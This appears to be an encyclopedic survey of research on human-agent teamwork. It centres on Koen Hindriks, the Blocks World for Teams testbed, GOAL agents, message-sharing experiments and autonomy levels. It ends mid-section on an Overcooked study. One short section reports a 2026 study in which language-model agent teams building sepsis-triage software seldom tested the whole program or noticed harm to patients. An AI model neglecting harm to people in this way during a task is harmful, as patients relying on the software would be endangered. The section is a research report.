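# Koen Hindriks on human-agent teamwork and the Blocks World for Teams testbed

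## The testbed and Hindriks's part in it

Blocks World for Teams (BW4T) is a computer game for studying how people work with software agents, which are programs that choose their own actions. Team members search a set of rooms for coloured blocks and carry them to a drop zone in a prescribed order, as fast as they can. A team may consist of people, agents, or both, in which case it is called a mixed team. The task is easy to learn, and a single player could probably finish it alone. It interests researchers because two players can waste a lot of time when neither knows what the other is doing.

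Koen Hindriks is the computer scientist behind GOAL, a programming language for writing such agents. He studied computing science at Groningen, took his doctorate at Utrecht and became an associate professor at Delft, according to TU Delft's *Koen V. Hindriks*. VU Amsterdam's *prof. dr. Koen Hindriks* lists him as Professor of Social Artificial Intelligence and head of the Social AI Lab. He had moved there by March 2019, when he signed *Two Assistant Professor Vacancies in Social AI @ VU Amsterdam* as a professor at the university (Hindriks, 2019).

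Johnson, Jonker, van Riemsdijk, Feltovich and Bradshaw introduced Blocks World for Teams (BW4T) in *Joint Activity Testbed* (2009), a three-page demonstration paper. The five worked in Delft and at a research institute in Florida. Hindriks did not invent the game but supplied the agent language GOAL, on which he and three co-authors had published in 2001. The GOAL home page names him as team lead and lists BW4T among the environments in which GOAL agents can run.

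Hindriks later used the testbed in his own research. *The Role of Communication in Coordination Protocols for Cooperative Robot Teams* (Wei, Hindriks and Jonker, 2014) compared what agents gain from different kinds of message. Wei also wrote a doctoral thesis on robot teamwork under him. Hindriks was also involved in van den Oever's (2020) master's thesis on lost messages, *The performance Impact of Communication Failure in BlocksWorld for Teams*. The title page lists him as supervisor at Delft, but the library record lists him as a committee member from Amsterdam. The project began in 2015, so he presumably changed universities while it was under way. Other researchers ran the experiments on agents that gain autonomy or explain themselves.

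### From towers to rooms

The testbed's name comes from Blocks World, an old puzzle in artificial intelligence. Blocks stand on a table in towers, and a planning program must find a series of moves that turns the starting arrangement into a target arrangement. Under the rules given in *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025), a gripper can pick a block up from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or take it off again. The gripper holds one block at a time and can grasp only a block with nothing on top. No block can have more than one other directly on it. The planner has complete information about where the blocks are, and no other agent moves them.

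BW4T keeps the blocks and the limit of one at a time. It drops the stacking, so that the order of delivery does the work that the order within a tower did before. Then it hides things and adds company. In 2012 Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, described the rules, and since three of the game's five designers are among that paper's authors, the description is close to first-hand:

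- A status bar shows every player which colours the team still has to deliver, and in what order.
- Players know the map but not where the blocks are. A player sees the blocks in a room only while standing in that room.
- A player carries one block at a time. A block of the wrong colour dropped in the drop zone vanishes from the game, and so does any block dropped in a hall.
- Only one player fits in a room, or in the drop zone. Anyone who tries to enter an occupied room gets a red bar and has to wait or go elsewhere.
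- Players never see each other. They can send messages, which appear in a chat box.

In the version that Asiala, McCarthy and Huang examined in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), players can chat only by choosing from predefined messages, which they can send to one teammate or to all. Typical messages in the 2012 study were that a room was empty or that the sender was on the way to a certain room.

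These restrictions suit the research. People working side by side coordinate largely by glancing at each other, which is hard for an experimenter to record. In BW4T, players can't see their teammates and have to be told where they are, so most of the coordination passes through the chat, where the server can log it. Players can still learn some things from the display, because the status bar advances when somebody delivers a correct block and the red bar shows that somebody is inside a room. The fixed menu of messages lets an agent act on a message from a person without having to understand free English. Harbers and colleagues explain that the players' bots move slowly on purpose, to leave people time to read, think and write.

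### One round, played twice

In an invented round with three rooms, a team of one person and one agent must deliver a red block and then a blue one. Room A is empty, room B holds a red block, and room C holds a red block and a blue one. Neither player knows at the start what the rooms hold, and in the first version neither sends a message.

The person looks into A, finds nothing and moves on to B. The agent reaches A a moment later and searches it again. Then it tries B, gets the red bar because the person is still inside, and goes to C, where it finds a red block and a blue one. The status bar still shows red as the next block, so the agent picks up the red one and sets off. But the person is already carrying the red block from B and delivers it first. The agent is now in a hall with a block that nobody needs. It cannot drop the block there without destroying it, so it walks back to C, puts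 the red block down, picks up the blue one and makes the trip again.

Each of the agent's moves was sensible given what it knew. The second search of A and the second red block are duplicated effort, work that adds nothing because a teammate has done it or is doing it. The attempt to enter B while the person was there is interference.

In the second version, the person first announces a search of A. The agent therefore starts with B, finds the red block and reports that it is delivering it. When the person leaves A, they know that the agent has the red block and that B needs no further search, so they go straight to C and pick up the blue block. They may have to wait at the drop zone, since a blue block dropped before the red one counts as wrong and vanishes. Otherwise, the two messages prevent any waiting or unnecessary walking.

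Researchers call this interdependence, meaning that one team member's work depends on what another does. They differ on how much of it BW4T contains. Harbers and colleagues call the players highly interdependent. Asiala and colleagues call cooperation in the game "opportunistic rather than strictly required", because each player could probably finish the job alone, only more slowly. Both descriptions fit the round above. The agent's best move depended throughout on what the person was doing, yet no block needed two carriers and no door needed a teammate to open it. BW4T is therefore good for measuring how much time coordination saves, but poor for studying tasks that fail unless two members act together, such as lifting something too heavy for one. That limit applies to the results in the following sections.

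The second idea that runs through this research is the shared mental model, the knowledge that team members have in common. Like most of the literature, Harbers and colleagues divide it into knowledge about the task (B holds a red block, the team still needs blue) and knowledge about the team (the agent is delivering red). In the first version of the round, the two players shared very little beyond the status bar and the map. In theory, teams with similar models coordinate better because each member can predict the others. Harbers and colleagues call the experimental evidence promising, but note that researchers have no common method for measuring how far a model is shared, which makes the theory harder to test.

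### How a GOAL agent chooses

A programmer can write a BW4T agent in Java or in GOAL, and GOAL has the advantage that the code shows the reasons for a move. A GOAL agent stores beliefs, which are statements it treats as true, such as that room A is empty. It also stores goals, which are statements it is to make true, such as that the team has delivered the whole sequence. These terms don't imply an inner life. A goal describes a state of the world but not how to reach it, so the programmer writes decision rules that determine what the agent does.

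*Towards Verifying a Blocks World for Teams GOAL Agent* (Jensen, 2021) describes how a GOAL agent runs as a cycle. The agent first processes new events, including what it perceives, and updates its beliefs. It then goes through its decision rules, each of the form "if this condition holds, do that", and by default takes the first one that applies. It carries out the action, updates its state and starts again.

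Harbers and colleagues printed two of the rules from their own BW4T agent. The search rule applies when the agent has the goal of delivering the sequence, is free to act and knows of no block to pick up, and when nobody has checked or is checking the next room on its list. The agent then adopts the goal of having that room checked and adds to its beliefs that it is the one checking it. Under the other rule, when the agent knows of a suitable block, it adopts the goal of delivering that block and notes that it is doing so. Delivery always comes before search because the search rule applies only when the agent has no block to fetch.

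Teamwork enters through the condition about other players. GOAL agents commonly query their beliefs in the style of Prolog, a logic programming language in which "not" means only that the program cannot find or derive the statement. The agent therefore treats the condition as met whenever it has no record of a teammate in the room, even if it has no evidence that the room is free. This is why the agent in the first version of the round searched an empty room that the person had just left.

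When the person announces a search of room A, the agent stores the belief that the person is checking A. The condition then fails for that room, so the agent does not search it. Similarly, when a teammate announces the delivery of a red block, Harbers and colleagues' agent turns to the next colour in the sequence. The two printed rules check the agent's beliefs, which teammates can add to by sending messages, and use no separate module for cooperation.

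That also means a wrong message does damage. Harbers and colleagues list the ways people let an agent down. A player reports a yellow block in a room, but it is gone by the time anyone arrives. A player promises to deliver an orange block and doesn't, or delivers the white block that somebody else had already claimed. Their agent revises its plans when it finds something unexpected in a room, and it leaves a surplus block in a room, where it isn't lost. A programmer has to think about such cases, because a GOAL agent by default gives up a goal only once it has achieved it. Otherwise, an agent whose goal is to deliver one particular red block would keep trying after a teammate had filled the slot with another.

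Because each action follows from a stated goal, an agent programmed this way can also report the goal behind each action ("to search for an orange block"). Harbers and colleagues based their explanation experiment on this ability.

### What became of the testbed

Groups outside Delft and Florida also adopted BW4T. *Modeling Communication of Collaborative Multi-Agent System under Epistemic Planning* (2019), for example, used a six-room map to plan what agents should tell each other. In one version, one agent stays put as commander while the rest search. Asiala and colleagues made the most systematic outside assessment while looking for a testbed for Sonalysts, an American company that builds military training simulations and wanted to start its own research on human-AI teams. Two raters scored eleven candidates on eight weighted criteria, for a maximum of 150 points.

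BW4T ranked fourth, with 85 points from one rater and 78 from the other. A bomb-disposal game built on Minecraft ranked first with 101 from both. The fantasy game Neverwinter Nights got 94 and 106, and an older Minecraft rescue game got 87 and 95. Both raters gave BW4T 8 out of 10 for how easy it is to plug in agents, but only 4 and 3 for the data it collects, a criterion that counted triple. The server logs each action with its time, and for each agent it records the correct and incorrect drops, the time spent standing still, the rooms entered and the number of messages sent. These data are enough for the experiments in this report, but the list is fixed. The scores deserve some caution because the raters worked mainly from published descriptions, and one noted not having reviewed the code.

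Asiala and colleagues decided to use the concept of BW4T but not its software. Its main developers had stopped supporting it, and because much of the work on it had taken place outside the United States, it was unclear whether the program would meet the company's required security standard. The lack of support, unlike the security question, should also concern a university laboratory. Johnson and others had by then described a successor, a three-dimensional game about clearing buildings, but Asiala and colleagues could find no public copy of its code. The BW4T repository still offers the original, with a warning that some options are not completely ready for use.

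Jensen's 2021 paper put the game to a different use. Jensen proved that a particular GOAL agent completes a particular BW4T task, using a logic for GOAL programs that Hindriks had helped to develop in 2007. The basic unit of the proof is a statement of the form {φ} a {ψ}: if φ holds of the agent's beliefs and goals before action a, then ψ holds afterwards. From such units Jensen built steps of the form "φ ensures ψ". To establish one of these steps takes two things:

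- every action the agent might take, starting from φ without ψ, either preserves φ or brings about ψ;
- at least one action is certain to bring about ψ.

The agent then goes to the room, goes to the block, picks it up, returns to the drop zone and puts it down, at which point it believes it has collected the block.

The proof is real, but it covers a very small world with one agent, one red block and a known map. The agent's beliefs include the block's position from the start, and actions take no time and always succeed. The logic has no model of the environment, so the theorem is about what the agent ends up believing. The proof leaves out teammates and hidden blocks, the two features that distinguish BW4T from a simple delivery task. Jensen acknowledges that the need for complete knowledge severely limits the method.

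Newer research has returned to the older Blocks World puzzle. The 2025 benchmark cited above for the puzzle's rules uses it to test agents built on large language models, which stack blocks without teammates. *Multi-Agent Goal Recognition with Team- and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning and Factorized Branch-and-Bound* (2026) has two teams of two. Instead of joining a team, as an agent does in BW4T, a program watches every move from outside and has to work out who is on which team and which of 1,092 possible stacks each team is trying to build.

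## Which messages help agents coordinate

Hindriks co-wrote two experimental papers on communication in agent teams, published in 2014 and 2018. Both studies used only software agents, so the results show how programs benefit from each other's messages, but not how much a busy person would read or believe.

For the 2014 experiment, Wei and colleagues used BW4T to compare belief messages, about what an agent has seen, holds or is doing now, with goal messages, about what it intends to do next. Teams of 5 or 10 agents searched maps of 12 or 24 rooms, and a single agent did the same job for comparison. Each map held 30 randomly placed blocks, and the team had to deliver 10 of them. In the easier task all 10 had the same colour, so the order of delivery didn't matter. In the harder one the simulator generated a random sequence of colours. The teams sent no messages, belief messages only, goal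 messages only, or both kinds, and the researchers ran every setup 50 times.

### Agents that don't communicate

A team without messages is in trouble from the first move. Suppose k agents each pick one of n rooms at random. The first can pick any room, the second avoids that room with probability (n − 1)/n, the third avoids both with probability (n − 2)/n, and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives the probability that all k agents pick different rooms:

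P = n! / ((n − k)! · n^k), for k ≤ n

If agents choose rooms at random, the probability P that they all choose different rooms is zero when there are more agents than rooms. With 4 agents and 4 rooms, P is 24/256, or 9.38%. On the 12-room map in the experiment, P is 38% for 5 agents and only 0.4% for 10. Four agents would need about 120 rooms to bring the risk of a clash below 5%. Sending every agent to the nearest room would not help, because they all start in front of the drop zone and nearly all would choose the same room.

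Wei and colleagues therefore looked for the best strategy without messages before testing any. For the ordered task, they chose an agent that picks its first room at random and from then on goes to the nearest room it hasn't visited. If a room is occupied, the agent skips it until it has nothing better to do, since a teammate already knows what is inside. If it is carrying a block that the team will need only later, it waits at the drop zone. The strategies they compared didn't differ significantly, but this one had the lowest average time and little variance. On the 12-room map, 10 of these agents were barely faster than 5, at 26.88 seconds against 27.26.

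### How an agent uses what it hears

In the belief condition, an agent reports each block it sees, with the block's identification number, colour and room. It also reports which block it is holding, when it enters or leaves a room and when it is at the drop zone. Its teammates apply four rules to this information:

- Don't explore a room that a teammate has already explored.
- Don't set off for a room, or for the drop zone, while a teammate occupies it.
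- Don't go after a block that a teammate is holding.
- Work out from the blocks that teammates are holding which colours are already on their way, and go for the next colour in the sequence.

In the goal condition, an agent announces which room it wants to enter, which block it wants to hold, or that it wants to be at the drop zone. The rules are similar, but they apply to plans. An agent doesn't choose a room or block that a teammate has already claimed, and it counts planned pick-ups when it works out which colour to fetch next. Two agents can still claim the same room at the same moment, so an agent can also drop a goal when it learns that a teammate has the same one.

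A goal message has the advantage of arriving earlier. By the time an agent reports that it is in room A, two others may already be walking there. If it had announced its plan to go there, they could have gone elsewhere. But the goal messages in this experiment gave a block's number and not its colour. An agent told that a teammate plans to pick up block 17 can't tell whether that will provide the red block the team needs, unless it has seen block 17 itself.

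### Less time or fewer collisions

These are the averages for 5 agents on the 12-room map with ordered colours:

| Messages | Time to finish | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.26 seconds | 0 |
| Goal messages | 22.23 seconds | 288 |
| Belief messages | 15.13 seconds | 318 |

Belief messages cut the time by 44.5% and goal messages by about 18%, with a similar number of messages. When all the blocks had the same colour, belief messages cut the time by only 34.15%. That makes sense because any block then counts whenever it arrives, so agents have less need to know what the others are carrying.

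For interference, the ranking was reversed. With 10 agents on the same map and task, goal messages removed 91.56% of it and belief messages only 61.6%. Wei and colleagues attribute the weaker task performance with goal messages to the searching agents still have to do. When agents share beliefs, the whole team learns what is in a room once one agent has searched it. When they share goals, they avoid getting in each other's way but still have to find the blocks themselves.

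Goal messages also did not significantly reduce duplicated effort, which the researchers attributed to the missing colours. They measured duplicated effort by counting blocks that agents dropped without helping the team. This count excludes repeated searches of empty rooms, although those searches add to the time.

Agents that sent both kinds of message stopped colliding altogether, but they weren't significantly faster than agents that sent only belief messages. Wei and colleagues argue that an agent that avoids every room a teammate occupies or has claimed sometimes has to walk to one farther away, which can take as much extra time as the collision would have. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how far the agents walked.

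### A much larger experiment outside BW4T

BW4T runs slowly, which limits how many teams and maps researchers can test. In *On the Effects of Team Size and Communication Load on the Performance*, Rozemuller, Neerincx and Hindriks (2018) therefore used their own MATLAB simulator, which is roughly 25,000 times as fast. The task is much the same, with locations instead of rooms and several types of resource instead of coloured blocks.

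An agent in this simulator normally goes to the nearest unvisited location and sends no messages. The researchers could switch four tactics on or off:

- starting at a random location;
- exploring at random after that;
- reporting which locations it has visited and what is there;
- announcing, when it picks up a resource, which type it is delivering.

This gives 16 strategies. The researchers tested them with teams of 1 to 100 agents on maps of 10, 20 and 40 locations, in four layouts, with task sequences of different lengths and different numbers of spare resources. They ran each combination 100 times, for a total of 1,555,200 runs.

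No strategy was best everywhere, and the layout made a large difference. On a grid, reports about locations brought a significant gain. When the locations lay along a straight line or were all equally far apart, delivery announcements helped instead.

To compare such different tasks, Rozemuller and colleagues put the times on a common scale. Zero is the theoretical minimum, which a team could reach only if it knew where everything was, and one is the average time of a single agent. Averaged over all the maps and tasks, about 7 agents that communicated could reach a score of 0.4, which took about 20 agents without communication. Beyond about 20 messages per agent, further messages improved the score little. These figures compare the best strategy for each combination of team size and number of messages, so they are a rule of thumb for a designer who can choose the strategy. With another strategy,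 7 agents that communicate may not match 20 that don't.

Announcing deliveries helped large teams more than reporting observations did, and the reports were useful only in small teams. Announcements also required fewer messages, since a team needs only one per required resource, whereas it sends a report for every discovery and every first visit. Rozemuller and colleagues think the announcements alone give a large team enough information to coordinate. Presumably a large team also searches the map quickly even without reports, so its main waste is several agents fetching the same resource.

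### Do the two experiments conflict?

In 2014 agents gained more from hearing what their teammates had observed, while in 2018 large teams gained more from hearing what their teammates were going to deliver. These results appear to conflict, but the 2014 goal messages didn't reveal the colour of the block, whereas the 2018 announcements named the type of resource, which is the equivalent of the colour, so teammates could move on to the next item at once.

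The timing differed too. In the 2018 experiment, an agent announced its target when it picked the resource up. In the 2014 experiment, an agent that picked up a block sent a belief message saying it was holding that block, and other belief messages had already given the block's colour. So the news that somebody was bringing the red block counted as a belief in 2014 and as a target in 2018, and both times it belonged to the more useful kind of message. This explanation is an inference from the two designs, and neither experiment tested it. One test would be to add the colour to the 2014 goal messages.

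A thesis on lost messages that Hindriks supervised offers some evidence that agents coordinate better when they announce what they intend to do. Van den Oever built several BW4T teams that differed mainly in what they communicated, and first ran them with every message arriving. Agents that reported only completed deliveries took 52.0 seconds on average, and those that also shared what they had seen in the rooms took 46.3. The time fell to about 30 seconds when agents also announced which block they meant to deliver, and their teammates could look up its colour from earlier reports. The comparison isn't clean, because only the announcing agents fetched blocks for later places in the sequence, but they could divide up that work only because each knew what the others had claimed.

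Other BW4T experiments, run without Hindriks, also gave mixed results. In *Enhancing team performance through effective communication*, Harbers, Jonker and van Riemsdijk (2012) compared the same four conditions as Wei and colleagues. According to Rozemuller and colleagues, Harbers and colleagues concluded that communicating intentions is more effective than communicating knowledge.

Singh, Sonenberg and Miller (2016), in *Communication and Shared Mental Models for Teams Performing Interdependent Tasks*, tried to explain such disagreements by varying how much the agents depended on each other. Teams of two or four agents delivered six blocks on nine-room maps. In the sequential task, one agent was responsible for the first three colours and the other for the last three. In four-agent teams, a pair of agents shared each half. In the team task, some blocks were so heavy that two agents had to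 lift them together, and the blocks could be delivered in any order.

With two agents on the sequential task, sharing knowledge of the world was significantly better than sharing intentions, even though intention messages did name the colour on this task. So the missing colour can't be the only thing that matters. Each agent had its own three colours, so neither could go after the other's block. There was little point in announcing a plan, but a tip about where to find a block was still useful. With four agents, two of them could go after the same block, and the advantage of world knowledge disappeared. On the team task, intentions were better in nearly all the comparisons. Singh and colleagues conclude that intentions contributed more in four-agent teams on every type of task, but their results show no significant difference on the sequential one.

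Li, Sun and Miller (2016), in *Communication in Human-Agent Teams for Tasks with Joint Action*, also added actions that require two agents, and likewise found that sharing goals contributed more than sharing beliefs. According to Singh and colleagues, when an agent announced that it was meeting the team's current need, the others could start on the next one.

Plans therefore seem worth announcing when teammates might otherwise duplicate work or when they have to act together, provided the announcement is detailed enough for them to choose something else. In the 2014 experiment, 5 or 10 agents all worked on one sequence of colours, so there would have been plenty of duplicated effort for goal messages that included the colour to prevent.

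Sharing more information also slowed some of Singh and colleagues' larger teams, because several agents would set off for the same newly reported block. The researchers attribute this to the rule their agents used to look ahead in the sequence, and accept that a better rule might avoid the problem.

### When messages get lost

Wei and colleagues made the task easier for their agents by making them always truthful, delivering every message, and letting them walk through each other in the halls. The agents therefore got in each other's way only at rooms and the drop zone. Real robots would also block each other in corridors, which would probably make large teams perform worse.

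Van den Oever's thesis shows that losing even a small share of messages can make a team fail. Teams of three, five or eight agents had to deliver six blocks of different colours within 110 seconds, and each recipient missed each message with a fixed probability. The share of runs that succeeded fell from 99.3% without losses to 27.9% at a loss rate of 5%.

The agents that announced their deliveries were the fastest when every message arrived, but they almost always failed when some messages were lost. In one version, an agent asked its teammates for permission before fetching a block and waited until all of them had replied. If a reply got lost, it waited forever, and this version succeeded in only one of 4,212 runs. In the other version, an agent started at once and gave way if a teammate had a better claim, which worked in 56 of 4,231 runs. Van den Oever suspects that two agents often ended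 up with the same claim while nobody fetched the first block in the sequence, so the whole team got stuck.

When messages were lost, the simpler teams still finished a little over half of their runs. Their main problem was losing track of the sequence. An agent that missed the news of a delivery might bring the same colour again, which destroyed the block. It then announced this useless delivery, and teammates who had been up to date skipped a colour that the team still needed.

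The overall success rate stayed between 27% and 29% at loss rates from 5% to 100%. Van den Oever concludes that it matters whether any messages are lost, but not how many. That is hard to believe for the simplest team, whose agents reported only deliveries. Three such agents delivering six blocks need only 12 messages to arrive, since each delivery is reported to two teammates. At a 5% loss rate, all 12 should arrive in about 54% of runs, and those runs should resemble the ones without losses. Yet this team's successful runs took 70.8 seconds on average at 5% loss and 70.4 at 100%, compared with 52.0 without losses. The simulation may have dropped far more messages than its setting implied. The thesis is therefore good evidence of how these teams fail when communication breaks down, but not of how much message loss they can tolerate.

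It also tested a remedy, which was to let agents check the team's progress when they entered the drop zone. Van den Oever had kept them from using the game's own count of correct deliveries so that they would depend on messages. With the check, they stopped wasting blocks, and the two simpler types of team succeeded in about 67% of all runs, including those without losses, up from about 60%. The announcing teams didn't improve, because checking the sequence doesn't help an agent that is waiting for a reply.

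### Teams of language models

Agents built on large language models can write to each other in ordinary English, but they may not act on the messages they receive. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a manager agent and eight programmer agents built software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had to balance catching nearly every case against keeping costs down. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the team's software had a detection rate about 59 percentage points lower than that of software built by a single agent using the same model.

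Adding a group chat helped somewhat with two of the five models, but not reliably. The best results came from putting one agent in charge of the whole system's safety, with authority to change anyone's code, and having the manager write a safety specification for everyone. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, notice harm to patients and try to fix it. In a statistical analysis, these behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents. The link was much weaker in a second task, recommending news articles. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models.

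## What happens when the agent gets more autonomy

The agents in the experiments above all decided for themselves where to go next. When a person joins the team, someone has to choose which of those decisions to leave to the agent. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, compared four options in BW4T with students in Delft. All five designers of the game co-wrote the paper, but Hindriks did not.

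Johnson and colleagues argue against the common assumption that more autonomous systems perform better. One of the paper's examples is a planning document in which the US Department of Defense promised to pursue greater autonomy for its unmanned systems. They accept that autonomy saves people work, but they think it also has a drawback that designers neglect.

### The predicted peak

Giving the agent more autonomy reduces burden, the work of directing it, but increases opacity, a team member's inability to tell what a teammate is doing or will do. Opacity increases because you also learn what the agent is doing when you command it. You know where it is if you have just sent it to room B, but you have to guess if you have only told it to get on with the game.

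Johnson and colleagues predicted that each increase in autonomy would reduce burden and increase opacity. Performance would improve at first, then decline once the confusion outweighed the saved effort, so the best level would be below full autonomy. They expected this only in systems that give the team no help with coordination.

The researchers also tried to rule out two other reasons why a team might do badly. People might trust an unreliable agent too much, so the researchers programmed one that made no mistakes. People might also steer a capable agent through every small move, so at each level of autonomy they were given only the most powerful commands the agent could handle.

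### From single moves to the whole job

The levels differ in how much the agent does on one command:

- At level 1 it makes single moves, such as going to a room, entering it or picking up a block. The person is in effect playing two characters at once.
- At level 2 it combines moves, so that one command takes it to a room and through the door. The person still makes all the decisions.
- At level 3 the person can tell it to find a colour, and it chooses which rooms to search. It always tries the nearest one it hasn't searched yet.
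- At level 4 the person gives a single command, to achieve the goal. The agent also decides when to search and when to deliver, and it can finish the whole sequence without help.

The researchers ranked the levels using an existing scale of autonomy and a measure called neglect tolerance, which is how long a person can ignore a robot before it stops being productive. At level 4 that time is unlimited.

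The agent used the strategy the researchers had most often seen people use in the game, and it remembered perfectly where it had been and what it had seen. It reported when it had finished a task and told the person nothing else. The two players could not exchange what they knew about the rooms or agree on who would do what.

The 24 participants, aged 19 to 39, first practised on a simpler version of the task until they were good at it. Each then played one game at every level, on a map of nine rooms with no colour repeated in the sequence. Afterwards they ranked the levels by how demanding the agent was, how aware they had been of its current and future actions, and how much they would like to play with it again.

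### Less work and less awareness

As predicted, participants found the agent less demanding at higher levels of autonomy but felt less aware of what it was doing and would do next. They also gave it fewer commands.

Johnson and colleagues checked the rankings with a Friedman test, which measures whether people's rankings agree more than they would by chance. With four levels, a result above 7.8 is significant at the 5% level, and identical rankings from all 24 participants would give 72. The result was 34.2 for burden and 49.7 for opacity, so participants agreed about both, but more about opacity. The evidence on burden is broader, though, because the number of commands is an independent measure. The evidence on opacity comes only from the survey at the end, since nobody paused the game to ask participants where the agent was.

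The performance results don't clearly support the prediction. Average finishing times improved at first and got worse at full autonomy, as expected, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.20). The agent spent much less time idle at the higher levels of autonomy, but its extra activity didn't get more done, since the teams entered about as many rooms and delivered about as many blocks at every level.

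The errors look worse for level 4. Both players held blocks of the same colour almost only at that level, which duplicated effort because each colour was needed once. The agent also blocked the person from entering a room far more often at that level. People lost 10 blocks by dropping them in the wrong place or order, five of them at level 4 and three at level 1. The researchers attributed the losses at level 1 to workload and those at level 4 to opacity.

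Most participants (63%) said the level 3 team had performed best, and only 17% chose level 4. Level 3 was also the level they most wanted to play again. Their reasons included "shared information", "predictable" and "automatic, but still have control". Some called the level 3 agent the cleverest, although the level 4 agent could do more.

### Did full autonomy make the teams slower?

Johnson and colleagues stress that 83% of participants (20 of 24) did not get their fastest time at level 4. This is weak evidence against full autonomy. If all four levels were equally good, each would be fastest for about a quarter of the participants, so we would expect 75% (18 of 24) to get their best time at another level. By chance, 20 or more would do so about one time in four.

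The researchers attribute the lack of statistical significance to the small time penalties for mistakes. A mistake such as fetching a redundant block added perhaps 30 seconds, while finishing times varied by about 160 seconds from run to run. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means the experiment was much too small to find the effect. If the 160 seconds is a standard deviation and each person's runs are independent, the experiment would need roughly 450 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a 30-second difference between two levels.

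The lost blocks are also inconclusive. If each of the 10 losses had been equally likely to occur at any level, five or more would have occurred at level 4 about 8% of the time. The vote for level 3 is much harder to attribute to chance. Fifteen of the 24 participants chose it, and if they had picked at random, that many would have done so only about once in 9,000 experiments. But they were voting on which team seemed to perform best, and people may well think better of a team they feel in control of.

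*RT4T*, a 2015 workshop paper by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, describes the experiment again and reports the same p-value. But its summary says that performance improved up to a point and then decreased, and it includes time among the measures that showed this, which is more than the data on time support.

### What else changed at level 4

Even the clearer differences in errors may not be due to autonomy in general. Only at level 4 could the agent choose which block to fetch. At the lower levels the person made that choice, so they had little reason to go after the same colour themselves. The researchers say the result for same-colour blocks is unsurprising. It seems to come from automating this decision without telling anyone what the agent chose.

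The agent probably also reported less at level 4. It reported when it had finished an assigned task. At level 3 that meant announcing each colour it found, but at level 4 its only assigned task was the entire sequence, so if it followed this rule literally, it had nothing to report until the game was over. The person also no longer had the commands for sending it elsewhere. A participant who disliked level 4 may therefore have objected to the silence or the lack of control, rather than to the agent making its own decisions.

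None of the experiment's four conditions combined high autonomy with support for coordination, so the study can't show that such support would have removed the problem, although the paper concludes that it would help. Testing this would have required a fifth condition, in which the same fully autonomous agent announced which block it was going to fetch and received the person's observations. Wei and colleagues' fully autonomous agents did gain from sharing their observations, which makes it plausible that such support would help, but those teams included no people.

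### Coactive design

The researchers' name for the remedy is coactive design. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, set out the method, which starts from how team members depend on each other and then asks what each of them has to be able to do. There are three requirements:

- Observability means that teammates can see the relevant parts of a member's status and of what it knows about the task.
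- Predictability means that they can rely on its next actions when planning their own.
- Directability means that they can influence what it does, through an order, a suggestion or a warning.

All three apply to people as well as machines. In BW4T, a level 4 agent could meet them by reporting that it is carrying the red block, announcing the room it will search next, and leaving the blue block alone when the person claims it. It could still play the whole game by itself. Explaining its actions may also make the agent less opaque, as discussed in the next section.

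Designers find out what a team needs by filling in a table. They divide the job into small steps and rate how well one member can perform each step and how much another could help. Johnson and colleagues call it hard interdependence when the performer can't manage without help, and soft interdependence when help is optional but makes the work faster or more reliable. Telling a teammate where the red block is would be soft interdependence.

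Most of what BW4T players can do for each other is soft in this sense. In an experiment described in the 2015 paper, twelve people played in teams of two to eight and could talk freely. Typically about 60% of what they said was optional help of this kind, such as saying where a colour was or who had just picked up a block. When the order of the colours was simple, they talked mostly about what was in the rooms and who should do what. As the order became more complex, they shifted mainly to progress updates. A level 4 agent that reports nothing until the end leaves out this kind of talk.

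### The evidence from a robot competition

The 2014 paper takes its evidence from the Virtual Robotics Challenge instead of BW4T. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran this competition, in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk over rough ground, drive a car and attach a hose to a tap. DARPA limited the amount of data teams could send, to encourage autonomy. The team from the Florida institute where Johnson worked accepted a penalty for using more data so that its operator could stay involved. It came first of 26 teams with 52 of 60 points, and the runners-up had 39.

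The team used its table to choose a different arrangement for each step of the hose task. The connection delay meant the operator could do little to help the robot balance, so the robot had to walk by itself. Recognising the hose was easy for a person, so the team didn't try to automate it. Neither the robot nor the operator could position the hand reliably, so the team let both of them do it.

The team had first tried to automate grasping the hose with a script, a recorded series of actions that the robot played back. It kept failing because the robot couldn't tell whether it had a proper grip and the operator had no chance to check. Playing the script one step at a time let the operator see what was coming, but any failure still meant starting again. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. During the five competition runs with the hose, only half of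 the 50 scripts ran without intervention. Eight failed, and the team recovered each time.

This is good evidence that the system could cope with failure. The story of the script is the closest thing to a comparison of the same automation with and without directability, but the paper gives no failure rate for the earlier versions. The victory is weaker evidence for the method, since the teams also differed in their people, software and how well their robots walked. A proper test would have given the same team two versions of the same robot.

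Later work has extended the idea but has not run that test. *Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022), from the same institute, describes software that implements the three requirements and demonstrates it with unmanned vehicles playing capture the flag. *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (2026), by Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues, presents 24 guidelines for teams of people and agents built on language models. Jonker, who helped design BW4T, is a co-author. The guidelines recommend that agents work transparently and that people and agents share the initiative on interdependent tasks. Ten experts assessed the guidelines, but the study did not compare teams working with and without them.

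Such a comparison might have been possible in RT4T, the successor to BW4T that the 2015 paper introduced. In this game, people and robots check every room of a building and separate the "good guys" from the "bad guys". Johnson and colleagues wanted it to record how a team adapts during the game as well as how long the team takes. For instance, two robots might both finish a course in five minutes even though one is twice as fast, because the faster one took bad turns. However, both experiments in the paper used BW4T, so it reports no results from RT4T.

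### Cooperation that the score doesn't show

A more recent experiment measured interdependence directly, but didn't vary the agent's autonomy. Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, paired 36 students, five of them in a pilot study, with agents in Overcooked, a video game about cooking and serving soup. Players can only move and handle objects, so the students couldn't give the agent orders, which makes the situation similar to level 4. The agents were trained with four methods meant to produce good partners for people they have never played with.

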